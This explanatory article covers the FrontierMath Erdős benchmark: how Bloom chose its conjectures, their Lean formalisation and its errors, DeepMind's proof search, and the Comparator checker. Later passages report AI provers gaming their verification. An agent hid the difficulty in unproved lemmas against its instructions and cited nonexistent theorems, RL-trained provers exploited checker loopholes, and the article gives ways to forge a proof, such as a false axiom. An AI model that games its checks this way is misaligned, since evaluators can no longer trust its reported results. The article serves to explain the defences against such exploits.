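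**Sunflowers (#20).** A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every pair has the same elements in common (Rao, *The Story of Sunflowers*, 2025). The sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 6, 7} form one, because any two of them share exactly the number 1. Erdős and Richard Rado proved in 1960 that a family of more than *n*! × 2ⁿ sets, each with *n* elements, must contain a sunflower of three sets. Some families of 2ⁿ sets contain none. For sets of ten elements, these bounds are about 3.7 billion and 1,024. Erdős conjectured that *cⁿ* sets suffice, without the factor *n*!, for some constant *c* that may depend on how many sets the sunflower should have. Mathematicians barely improved the upper bound until 2018, according to *The Sunflower Problem* (Bell, Chueluecha and Warnke, 2021). The paper also lists uses of sunflowers in fast matrix multiplication and cryptography, so the problem is connected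 to other areas of research.

**Happy ending (#107).** Any five points in the plane with no three on a line include four that are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, meaning one without dents. The conjecture is that 2^(*n* − 2) + 1 is the smallest number of points that guarantees a convex polygon with *n* corners. That makes 9 points for a pentagon and 17 for a hexagon.

The **Hadwiger–Nelson problem (#508)** is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart have different colours. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each value.

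Like Bloom's website, the benchmark includes problems by other people that Erdős liked and popularised, such as Hadwiger–Nelson. Adamczewski and Bloom also name #500 as an example, but it is not in their list of 68 conjectures. The mention may be left over from an earlier selection.

### Sidon sets and the limits of independence

Bloom chose the problems so that no solution to one, positive or negative, would immediately solve another. Otherwise, a model could get credit for several problems with a single idea. His choice relied on a judgement about what mathematicians currently know. Adamczewski and Bloom note that an unexpected implication between two of the problems would be an interesting result in its own right.

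Problems can still be related without one implying another. Seven of the 68 conjectures are about Sidon sets. A set of whole numbers is a Sidon set if every pair of its members has a different sum, counting a number paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 5, 7} qualifies, because its ten sums are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14, but {1, 2, 5, 6} does not, because 1 + 6 = 2 + 5. Sidon sets are named after Simon Sidon, who brought a question to Erdős in 1932, as Balogh, Füredi and Roy recount in *An upper bound on the size of Sidon sets* (2022).

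The paper doesn't identify the seven conjectures, but the problem statements suggest they are #30, #39, #41, #241, #324, #773 and #1206.

The oldest line of work concerns #30, which asks how large a Sidon set of integers between 1 and *N* can be. The maximum is close to √*N*, and the conjecture is that it differs from √*N* by at most a constant times *N*^ε, for every ε > 0. In 1941 Erdős and Pál Turán gave an argument that limits the size to √*N* + *N*^(1/4) + 1. The best bound that MathWorld lists, from 2026, is √*N* + 0.945*N*^(1/4) + 0.447. Mathematicians have reduced the *N*^(1/4) term by about 5 percent in 85 years, but proving the conjecture would require replacing it with a far smaller term. The theoretical framework for the latest improvement grew out of work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that searches for better programs.

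Problem #39 concerns infinite Sidon sets. A greedy construction, which goes through the whole numbers in order and keeps each one that does not create a repeated sum, gives such a set with at least about *N*^(1/3) members up to *N*. Bloom's entry for the problem gives the record as roughly *N*^0.41, which Imre Ruzsa achieved in 1998. The conjecture is that some infinite Sidon set achieves an exponent arbitrarily close to 0.5.

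Two of the others, #41 and #241, are about sums of three numbers instead of two. The remaining three are about Sidon sets of cubes, squares and polynomial values. The cubes as a whole are not a Sidon set, because 1³ + 12³ = 9³ + 10³, but #1206 is the conjecture that one can always form a Sidon set from a fixed share of the first *N* cubes. #773 is a slightly weaker conjecture about squares, and #324 is about finding a polynomial whose values at 0, 1, 2 and so on never produce the same sum from two different pairs.

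Adamczewski and Bloom concede that one new insight into Sidon sets might settle all seven problems, about a tenth of the benchmark, but they would find that very surprising. The problem statements support their view, since progress on #30 requires a tighter limit on the size of finite sets, #39 requires constructing an infinite one, and #1206 depends on special properties of cubes.

Besides the Sidon problems, the benchmark has a cluster of four conjectures (#571, #714 and both parts of #713) about the largest number of links a network can have without containing a given bipartite network. A network is bipartite if its points split into two groups with links only between the groups. An advance in this area could also help with several conjectures at once.

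Hadwiger–Nelson is the only deliberate exception to the rule of independence. Its three conjectures are that the plane needs exactly 5, exactly 6 and exactly 7 colours, so at most one can be true. A proof that it needs exactly 5 would disprove the other two, so a single theorem would resolve 3 of the 68 conjectures, more than GPT-6 Astra resolved in its whole benchmark run. A model would still have to find the proof three times, because it attempts each conjecture separately. Ruling out one of the three answers would leave the other two open.

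### One mathematician's judgement

Bloom calls the selection "very personal and subjective" and expects that anyone else interested in Erdős problems would have chosen a different list. No other mathematician appears to have published an opinion on the list as a whole.

For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI had an editorial board of mathematicians and sorted the problems into tiers of significance. Even so, Litt, a board member, wrote in a comment on Epoch AI's website that he did not care for some of the problems, although he was willing to defer to specialists. The Erdős benchmark has no board or tiers, so readers can't tell from the list alone whether a model resolved two of Bloom's hardest problems or two of his easiest.

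Bloom's taste influenced the choice of subjects. His own field, arithmetic combinatorics, combines number theory and combinatorics, and the paper acknowledges a heavy bias towards topics that both he and Erdős liked. AI also does comparatively well in these subjects. Bloom told Physics World that AI seems much better at some types of mathematics than others, and that as far as he knew it had done nothing interesting in category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. The benchmark contains no category theory and hardly any analysis or algebra, so a model's score may overstate its ability in mathematics as a whole.

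Prizes would have been a more objective basis for the selection, but a poor one, as covering systems again show. *The Odd Covering Problem and Its Relatives, Part I* lists a $1,000 prize from Erdős for settling whether the smallest modulus of a covering system can be arbitrarily large, a question Bob Hough has since answered. For the odd covering problem, which was still open in August 2026, Erdős offered only $25, and only for a proof that no odd covering system exists. The mathematician John Selfridge offered $2,000 for an example of one.

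Erdős's prizes were inconsistent even within a single problem. According to Bloom's entry for #39, Erdős first offered $25 for an infinite Sidon set that grows like *N^c* with *c* greater than 1/3. He later offered $100 for an easier task, finding any set that outgrows *N*^(1/3) by an unbounded factor. Bloom's list includes some problems with large prizes, such as #30 at $1,000, but it also includes many with no prize and omits some open problems with large prizes.

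Bloom relied more on how much attention a problem had received. Mathematicians have worked on most of the chosen problems for decades. That is better evidence of difficulty than open status alone, since many open problems have simply been forgotten, but it is not conclusive. Bloom says in his comment for Epoch AI that mathematicians have often overestimated a problem's difficulty until someone found a surprisingly simple proof. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, so either some were easier than they had seemed or AI was improving very fast.

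He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this calibre. AI had already helped to settle around 100 Erdős problems by February, so at most one in twenty of its results met his standard. The estimate is rough, and the paper names only #90, #146 and #183 as clear cases.

The last of these has independent support. Problem #183 is to find how large a network can be if every two points are linked, each link has one of *k* colours, and no triangle has a single colour. OpenAI's model proved that the maximum size grows faster than exponentially in *k*. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called this a major open problem that he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime.

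The timing also affects the scores, because Bloom chose from the problems still open after AI companies and hobbyists had worked through the website for months. Of the 68 conjectures, 50 come from the same library of Lean statements that supplied DeepMind's 353, so DeepMind's agent had probably tried many of them and failed. Any problem that an earlier model could solve cheaply had a good chance of being solved before August, so the older models' scores of zero are less surprising.

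GPT-6 Astra may have received less credit because of the same effect. If Bloom had drawn up his list in July, before OpenAI announced Astra's solutions to #146 and #183, he would probably have included both problems.

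## Writing the conjectures in Lean

Each problem on Bloom's list began as a sentence or two of ordinary mathematical prose, often with words whose exact meaning mathematicians infer from context. A computer cannot check a proof against such a sentence, so Adamczewski and Bloom treat the Lean version of each conjecture as authoritative, and a model must prove or disprove it exactly as written. If the translation is wrong, a correct proof may not answer Erdős's question.

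### Problem #1, line by line

Problem #1 is about sum-distinct sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4} is sum-distinct because its eight subsets, including the empty one, have the sums 0 to 7. The set {1, 2, 3} is not, because 1 + 2 = 3.

The problem is how small the maximum of a sum-distinct set of *n* numbers can be. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(*n* − 1) form such a set, and their maximum is half of 2ⁿ. Some other sets have a smaller maximum. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1*, a documentation page of the Formal Conjectures library, gives the smallest possible maximum as 13 for a set of five and 161 for a set of nine, which are 41% of 2⁵ and 31% of 2⁹. Erdős conjectured that this percentage never falls below some fixed positive level. Number theorists write the conjecture as *N* ≫ 2ⁿ, where the set's members lie between 1 and *N*.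 Here ≫ means "at least a constant multiple of", not "much greater than".

The library's statement of June 2025 is equivalent to the following. The benchmark's own copy may differ in its details.

```lean
theorem erdos_1 :
    ∃ C > (0 : ℝ),
      ∀ (N : ℕ) (A : Finset ℕ),
        IsSumDistinctSet A N →
        N ≠ 0 →
        C * 2 ^ A.card < N
```

**`∃ C > (0 : ℝ)`** means that there is a real number *C* greater than 0. The type ℝ is essential. If *C* had to be a natural number, it would be at least 1, and the theorem would imply that *N* is always greater than 2ⁿ, which is false for the set {1, 2, 4} with *N* = 4.

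**`∀ (N : ℕ) (A : Finset ℕ)`** means "for every natural number *N* and every finite set *A* of natural numbers". Because *C* comes first, a single constant has to work for all sets. If these two lines changed places, *C* could depend on the set, and the problem would become trivial because a proof would only have to pick a tiny *C* each time.

**`IsSumDistinctSet A N →`** is the assumption that *A* meets a separate definition, which requires that its members lie between 1 and *N* and that different subsets have different sums. A mistake in that definition would change the theorem without changing any of the lines above.

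**`N ≠ 0 →`** excludes a case that few mathematicians would think to mention. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and if *N* is 0, the only set between 1 and *N* is the empty set. It counts as sum-distinct, and since 2⁰ = 1, the last line would require *C* to be less than 0. Without this assumption, a model could use the empty set to disprove the conjecture.

**`C * 2 ^ A.card < N`** is the inequality, where `A.card` is the number of members of *A*. Writing "less than" instead of "at most" makes no difference, since *C* can always be slightly smaller.

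To disprove the conjecture, a model has to show that for every *C* greater than 0, some sum-distinct set has *N* at most *C* × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra did this in attempts that exceeded the $300 budget.

### Stock phrases

Lean and Mathlib have standard forms for many of the phrases that recur in Erdős's problems.

| In words | In Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *N* ≫ 2ⁿ | `∃ C > 0, ∀ N A, …` | One positive constant works in every case |
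| *f*(*n*) tends to infinity | `Tendsto f atTop atTop` | *f*(*n*) eventually stays above any given bound |
| An error term *o*(1) | `Tendsto o atTop (nhds 0)` | The term shrinks towards 0 |
| For all sufficiently large *N* | `∀ᶠ N in atTop, …` | There are no exceptions beyond some point |
| For all sufficiently small ε > 0 | `∀ᶠ ε in nhdsWithin 0 (Set.Ioi 0), …` | There are no exceptions below some positive threshold |
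| For infinitely many *n* | `∃ᶠ n in atTop, …` | There are examples beyond every point |

Problem #126, the other conjecture that GPT-6 Astra resolved during the benchmark run, uses the second form. It concerns the primes that divide at least one of the pairwise sums of *n* natural numbers. The smallest possible number of different primes is *f*(*n*), and the conjecture is that *f*(*n*) divided by the logarithm of *n* tends to infinity.

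In Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 126*, the quotient is `f n / Real.log n`. At *n* = 1 the logarithm is 0, and Lean defines any number divided by 0 as 0, so the quotient is 0 there. This meaningless value doesn't affect the limit, which does not depend on the first few terms. In a claim about every *n*, such as #1, a value like this could change whether the statement is true.

The statement also begins by assuming that *f* is the function just described. If the definition of *f* contained a contradiction, no function would satisfy this assumption, and the theorem would be vacuously true.

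### Where the 68 statements came from

Most of the statements come from Formal Conjectures, a collection that Google DeepMind opened to the public in May 2025. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection has 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open research problems. The rest are solved problems, textbook results and small tests. Erdős's problems account for 3,424 statements, more than any other source.

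The benchmark's numbers add up as follows:

| Source | Problems with one conjecture | Problem with several | Conjectures | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Conjectures | 47 | #508, with three | 50 | 48 |
| AI translation for the benchmark | 16 | #713, with two | 18 | 17 |
| Total | 63 | 2 | 68 | 65 |

Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best. Another advantage of the library's statements is that people wrote them before anyone had a proof, so they couldn't tailor the statements to fit one. For its formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI used the library's existing statement and changed only technical details such as imports and notation.

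Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 17 problems from ordinary mathematics into Lean, a process called autoformalization. Bloom then checked that each result matched the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom do not name the AI system or report how many drafts needed correction. In its announcement, Epoch AI said that the 18 statements were fairly simple and had passed an initial review, but that its staff were "not Lean experts" and errors might remain.

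Bloom can judge what an Erdős problem means as well as almost anyone, but a reviewer also has to know Lean, including details such as the fact that its natural numbers include 0. Formal Conjectures requires human reviewers with both kinds of expertise for every contribution, so the 18 new statements probably carry a higher risk of error than the other 50.

### Questions without a yes or no

A model can prove or disprove only a definite claim, but the Hadwiger–Nelson problem (#508) is the question of how many colours the plane needs. This number is called the chromatic number of the plane.

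Formal Conjectures handles such questions with a placeholder for the answer. A solver fills in a value and proves it correct. Lean can check the proof but, as Firsching and colleagues point out, not whether the answer is meaningful. For Hadwiger–Nelson, a solver could fill in "the chromatic number of the plane" and prove that it equals itself, and a person would have to reject that answer.

Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three claims, that the number is exactly 5, exactly 6 or exactly 7. The 50 statements from Formal Conjectures therefore include three adaptations. Three claims are enough because mathematicians have ruled out all other values. An equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 shows that two colours are too few, and slightly larger arrangements of points rule out three. Aubrey de Grey ruled out four in 2018 with an arrangement of more than 1,000 points, according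 to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 508*. For the upper limit, John Isbell observed in 1950 that seven colours are enough if one tiles the plane with regular hexagons and colours them in a repeating pattern, according to MathWorld's *Hadwiger-Nelson Problem*.

To prove the first claim, which says "exactly", a model that found a way to colour the plane with five colours would also need a Lean proof that four are too few. De Grey's proof of this is not written in Lean. The five-colouring alone would disprove the claims for 6 and 7.

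Problem #713 contains two yes-or-no questions about the largest number of links that a network of *n* points can have without containing a given bipartite network *G*. Each question became a conjecture. The first conjecture is that for every *G* with at least two links, this maximum is approximately *c* × *n*^α for large *n*, where *c* is positive and α is at least 1 and less than 2. For example, if *G* is three points in a row, linking the points in separate pairs gives the maximum of about *n*/2 links, so *c* is 1/2 and α is 1. The second conjecture is that every such α is a rational number, or fraction.

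Settling one conjecture would not settle the other. A network with an irrational exponent would disprove the second but leave the first open. A network with no exponent would disprove the first without affecting the second, which applies only to exponents that exist.

The condition "at least two links" prevents another trivial disproof. If *G* is a single link, a network that avoids it has no links, and zero is not approximately *c* × *n*^α for any positive *c*.

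### 291 corrected errors

Wrong statements are the main remaining risk in a benchmark of this kind. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have corrected 291 wrong statements, which Firsching and colleagues sort into six types.

| Type of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation: the translator drops a condition or puts a quantifier in the wrong place | 140 | In #944, the statement fixed the points of a graph in advance instead of letting the solver choose them |
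| Semantic: a Lean definition works differently from what the translator assumed | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" also covered the zeros beyond a polynomial's last term |
| Implicit convention: the source leaves out something that experts take for granted | 23 | The source for #128 had "subgraph" for "induced subgraph" |
| Reporting: the problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | In #918, "at most" was missing before an infinite number |
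| Syntactic: Lean groups the symbols in an unintended way | 9 | #1054 had a bracket in the wrong place |
| Mathematical: the source itself is wrong | 1 | #728 lacked an upper limit |

The first two types and the syntactic errors arose in translation and together account for 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. Many were tiny. The polynomial example came from a definition that required every coefficient to be odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those beyond the highest power are all 0, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition, so any theorem that took it as a hypothesis was vacuous.

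The one mathematical error affected #728, which Barreto and Price solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in January. The problem is to find whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* that satisfy a divisibility condition, with *a* + *b* exceeding *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* explains that the version on Bloom's website was trivial because it set no upper limit on the excess. The corrected statement requires the excess to lie between two multiples of log *n*.

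Problem #128, one of the benchmark's 68 conjectures, is roughly that a graph must contain a triangle if every large part of it has many links. The parts must be induced subgraphs, which keep all the links between the selected points. If ordinary subgraphs were allowed, which may leave links out, one could select half the points and remove every link, so no graph would meet the assumption and the conjecture would be vacuous. Adamczewski and Bloom's description correctly includes the word "induced". Firsching and colleagues also list later corrections to a quantifier and an inequality in the Lean statement, but they give no dates, so it is unclear whether the benchmark's copy includes all of them.

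To estimate how many errors remained, Firsching and colleagues audited a random sample of 100 statements from an early snapshot of the library, none of them categorized as open problems. They found 14 that did not match their source. Of these, seven were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. If the benchmark had the same error rates, about ten of its 68 statements would not match their source, including about two that would be too weak. The actual numbers are probably lower, because Bloom picked or reviewed the statements and many errors in the library have been corrected since that snapshot.

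### Defects in other Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such defects in five widely used Lean benchmarks of mostly competition and textbook problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that search Lean statements for known traps, such as division without a guarantee that the divisor is not 0, or subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean gives 2 − 3 = 0.

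Across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems, the programs raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a certificate that a computer can check, such as a counterexample to the statement. These figures are not error rates, because many problems occur in several versions. Half of the 398 cases come from ProverBench alone, whose files contained axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could "solve" a problem by citing one.

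To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two, so the errors had made the provers look worse than they were. In ProofNet, some statements were too weak, which inflated the provers' scores. Those scores fell when the researchers tested the provers on a corrected version.

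In FrontierMath Erdős, a translation error that makes a statement false would raise scores, because a model can disprove the statement, often with a trivial counterexample such as the empty set, and a disproof earns full credit. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from two conjectures, so such an error in one of them would have accounted for half of it.

People sometimes disagree about whether a statement is defective. In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, proved a Lean version of #124. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call that version a misformalization, weaker than what Erdős intended. Bloom wrote in a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025) that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem Erdős had asked "in at least one source". Both can be right, since Erdős sometimes stated the same problem in different ways.

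### DeepMind's search over 353 statements

The largest test of the library's Erdős statements so far is a search that DeepMind reported in May 2026 and later published in *Science*. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran an agent called AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements the library marked as open (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026).

The agent starts from a Lean file with the statement and an empty space for the proof. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write partial proofs, run them through Lean and use the error messages to revise them. They can pass smaller gaps to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained to prove competition problems in Lean. A cheaper model compares and ranks the partial proofs, and new attempts build on the more promising ones. The search stopped if there was no proof after 3,000 rounds.

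The table lists the nine statements that the agent resolved. The last column follows Adamczewski and Bloom's account.

| Problem | Statements resolved | Subject | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| #12 | 2 | How dense a set can be if no member divides the sum of two larger ones | Open, with one of three parts left |
| #26 | 1 | A variant that Tenenbaum posed | Resolved |
| #125 | 1 | Sums of numbers with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 or base 4 | Resolved |
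| #138 | 1 | Growth of the van der Waerden numbers | Open, as the result concerns a variant |
| #152 | 1 | Isolated sums in Sidon sets | Resolved |
| #741 | 2 | Splitting a set into two parts that both have many sums | Marked as solved, depending on the meaning of "density" |
| #846 | 1 | Infinite sets of points and the lines through them | Resolved |

The four unambiguous successes are #26, #125, #152 and #846. For #26, the agent disproved a weaker claim than the original, which also disproves the original.

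The variant of #138 is much easier than the question in the benchmark. The agent proved that the gap between consecutive van der Waerden numbers tends to infinity, while the benchmark's conjecture is that the *k*-th root of *W*(*k*) tends to infinity. For the square numbers, for example, the gaps (3, 5, 7 and so on) grow without limit, but the *k*-th root of *k*² approaches 1.

The results were still substantial. The two parts of #12 had been open for 56 years, and several papers had addressed them. After the search, the researchers tried simpler agents on the nine statements. The simplest, which used Gemini and Lean without AlphaProof or the ranking, also proved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on #125 and #138 but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The comparison covers only statements that the full agent had already resolved, so it does not show whether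 the simplest agent would have resolved any of the other 344.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined a sample of the failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma that only reworded the problem slightly, even when the instructions forbade this. In other cases it relied on supposedly known theorems that did not exist. Neither approach worked, because Lean tracks every unproved step.

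In a separate test, the team had Gemini translate 492 open questions from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences into Lean. To guard against bad translations, the agent had to prove that each Lean definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence before it could attempt the conjecture. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and previously unproved. Checks like this are harder to devise for the many Erdős problems that have no list of known values.

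### Three meanings of "density" in #741

After each success, experts on DeepMind's team checked whether the Lean statement matched the original problem. For #125 and #741, the difficulty was the word "density".

The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, found by counting the members up to *N*, dividing by *N* and letting *N* grow. For the even numbers, the result approaches 1/2. For the numbers that begin with the digit 1, it keeps rising and falling. Their share is 1/9 up to 999 but about 5/9 up to 1,999, and this pattern repeats with each additional digit. In such cases, mathematicians use the lower density, here 1/9, and the upper density, here 5/9. The exact density, also called natural density, exists only if the two are equal.

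The first part of #741 concerns a set *A* for which the sums of pairs of members have positive density. The question is whether one can always divide *A* into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The agent first used exact density and found the answer was no. The team then changed the statement to upper density, and the agent proved the answer was yes. The question is still open for lower density.

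The same sentence led to a disproof, a proof and an unsolved problem. If Erdős meant lower density, the agent resolved eight statements instead of nine, and #741 is not fully solved. For #125, the team changed the statement to lower density and the agent resolved that version too, which Adamczewski and Bloom count as an unambiguous success.

Each conjecture in the benchmark has one Lean statement, fixed before a model starts, so nobody can choose the most favourable reading afterwards, but the statement still has to use the right reading. Of the 68 short descriptions, only the one for #371 contains the word "density". The conjecture is that the largest prime factor of *n* + 1 is larger than that of *n* for a set of *n* with density 1/2. Because it gives an exact value, it is usually read as saying that both the upper and the lower density are 1/2.

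### Have any of the 68 been corrected?

Attempts to solve the conjectures also test whether the Lean statements are correct. DeepMind regularly runs its provers on Formal Conjectures for this purpose, and an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often exposes an error. In the benchmark run, five models made 340 attempts and could succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture. The only two successes, both by GPT-6 Astra, cost over $200 each. If many statements had been trivially true or false by mistake, the models would probably have resolved more of them, and more cheaply.

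The evidence is better for the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved in the benchmark run or in additional attempts. Bloom wrote an informal account relating each solution to the original problem, and none of the solutions depends on a trivial case such as the empty set.

Attempts are much less likely to expose a statement that is wrong but still hard. To find the error, someone has to compare the statement with Erdős's question and look up every definition it uses. A shared definition can affect several conjectures. Google DeepMind defines a Sidon set once for the whole library, and several of the benchmark's conjectures concern such sets.

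Epoch AI said in September that it was seeking further expert review. As of 23 November, its benchmark page still described the same procedure and mentioned no corrected statements or review results. Someone may still have corrected a statement in the public code without announcing it. Formal Conjectures never changes a numbered version and puts corrections only into the next one, so that scores remain comparable. The FrontierMath Erdős paper sets out no such rule for the 68 conjectures.

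## How a submitted proof is checked

After a model writes a Lean proof of a conjecture or its negation, a program called Comparator accepts or rejects it without human involvement. According to the program's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the organisation that develops Lean (the Lean FRO) originally wrote it for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematical problems.

### Why compiling without errors is not enough

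In everyday work, Lean users rely on a simpler sign, the blue double check marks that appear beside a theorem in the editor when Lean accepts it. According to Lean's reference manual, this is sufficient for honest authors, who may make mistakes but don't try to get around the system. The manual recommends stricter checks for proofs that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

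A two-line example from Lean's *Axioms*, another chapter of the manual, illustrates the problem:

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False

theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

Lean compiles this without an error. The first line declares a false statement as an axiom, and the second validly deduces from it that 2 = 5. In a long submission, the axiom could be thousands of lines away from the theorem that depends on it.

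Flaws in Lean itself can also produce misleading check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows check marks beside a nonsensical proof that exploited a bug outside the kernel.

Training models with reinforcement learning makes such gaps more dangerous, because it rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, whether or not the proof is valid. Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a flaw even if nobody intended it to. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such cases among the published proofs of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. An automatic search command had reported success, but the kernel had never properly checked the theorems. They conclude that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are thin evidence for such a general claim,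 but with scores as low as those on FrontierMath Erdős, even one false proof would badly distort the results.

### From the workspace to the verdict

Each attempt uses two Docker containers, which are isolated environments, neither of which has network access. The model works in the agent container, where it can run any command and compile any number of drafts. The comparator container has a clean copy of Lean, and Comparator checks the submission there against Epoch AI's trusted copy of the conjecture.

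Only the submission's Lean source code leaves the agent container, so the model cannot affect the verdict by accidentally or deliberately changing its own copy of Lean, Mathlib or the conjecture.

The separation also meets one of the conditions in Comparator's documentation. Compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary programs, and such a program could alter the trusted statement. Comparator's guarantees therefore hold only if nobody has already compiled the submission, or any other untrusted file, in the environment where the check runs. A model compiles its drafts constantly, so the check has to run in a different environment.

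Comparator then works through these steps:

1. It compiles the trusted statement and exports the result as plain data.
2. It compiles and exports the submission in the same way. Both compilations run in a sandbox, which severely limits where a program can write files.
3. It compares the submitted theorem, and every definition the theorem's statement uses, with the trusted version.
4. It lists the axioms on which the proof depends and rejects the submission if any of them is not on the permitted list.
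5. It replays the submission through Lean's kernel from the beginning.

The last three steps run outside the sandbox, where code in the submission can't interfere with them. Comparator reads the exported data instead of loading Lean's compiled files, because a manipulated compiled file could be used in an attack.

### What the checks guarantee

The comparison in step 3 ensures that the model has proved the conjecture and not just a similar statement. For example, swapping two lines in the Lean statement of #1 would make the theorem trivial, though it would look almost the same.

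Comparator requires the theorem's text and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's most basic ones, to match the original. Otherwise, a submission could redefine sum-distinct sets so that no set qualifies, which would make #1 vacuous without changing its text.

The benchmark permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's *Axioms and Computation*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, explains what they assert.

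| Axiom | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other | "*n* is even" and "*n* + 1 is odd" |
| `Quot.sound` | When one groups objects by a relation, related objects become equal in the new collection | If one groups whole numbers by their remainder on division by 7, then 3 and 10 become the same element |
| `Classical.choice` | If a collection has at least one member, one can pick a member without a rule for finding it | From a proof that an equation has a solution, one can take a solution and work with it |

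Together these axioms imply the law of the excluded middle, which states that every proposition is either true or false. They add nothing that would surprise a mathematician, and according to the manual, they are known to be consistent.

The axiom check also exposes unfinished proofs. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and records each use as an axiom, so a gap shows up on the list even if it is in a minor lemma that the main theorem uses only indirectly.

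Native evaluation is another shortcut that fails this check, because Lean records it as an additional axiom. It lets Lean's compiler carry out a calculation, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. The compiler is much larger than the kernel, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that bugs in this part of Lean have produced proofs of false statements. The kernel is often much slower, though, so a proof that depends on checking a huge number of cases might be impractical without native evaluation.

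The replay ensures that the kernel has checked every step. The kernel normally checks a theorem while Lean compiles the file, but a program inside the file can add a theorem without that check. Comparator therefore ignores any checks made during compilation and checks the entire submission again.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the replay as a defence against faulty proof commands in general. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Comparator does not address the bug behind the three DeepSeek proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom's account is more convincing here, because a theorem that never had a valid proof should fail when the kernel checks it again. Lean's developers have also fixed the bug.

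### What still has to be trusted

Adamczewski and Bloom write that the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox must still be trusted. The manual adds two assumptions: that Lean's logic is sound, and that the trusted statement correctly expresses the intended problem, which no proof checker can judge. Comparator's documentation also mentions the operating system and the hardware.

Comparator's repository dates only from June 2025, and an early description on Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* warned that nobody had independently tested the program's resistance to malicious input. The current documentation no longer has this warning, but it includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox software.

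The kernel has had much more use and scrutiny than Comparator. Even so, its developers fixed a series of serious bugs in 2026, most of them shortly before Epoch AI published its results.

### Eight soundness bugs in two months

A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a false statement pass as proved. Some of the 2026 bugs would not have affected Comparator because they depended on code running alongside the kernel, but others could have led it to accept a false proof. Comparator can guard against this by also running nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language.

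The table draws on the 2026 release notes for Lean 4.32.1, 4.32.2, 4.33.0 and 4.34.0. It counts only confirmed soundness bugs and lists each one under the release that first fixed it.

| Release | Bugs | Who found them | Comparator with Lean's kernel alone | Comparator with nanoda as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Safe | Safe |
| 28 July | 1 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Vulnerable | Safe only with an up-to-date nanoda |
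| 10 August | 3 | Not stated | Vulnerable to one | Safe |
| 14 September | 3 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Apparently vulnerable to all three | Vulnerable to one |

The bug of 28 July attracted the most attention. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account from the website of Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. On 25 July Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on a missing check in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

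Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version had an unrelated bug, which the maintainers had just fixed in a newer one, and the proof exploited both bugs. The second kernel still made it harder for an invalid proof to pass, since the proof had to exploit a bug in each, but this protection depended on keeping both up to date.

Epoch AI expects false proofs to pass the check only very rarely, and to be fairly easy to recognise when they do. The 2026 record supports this for proofs written in good faith. According to Lean's notes, for example, the September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so a model's good-faith attempt to prove a theorem would be very unlikely to trigger one.

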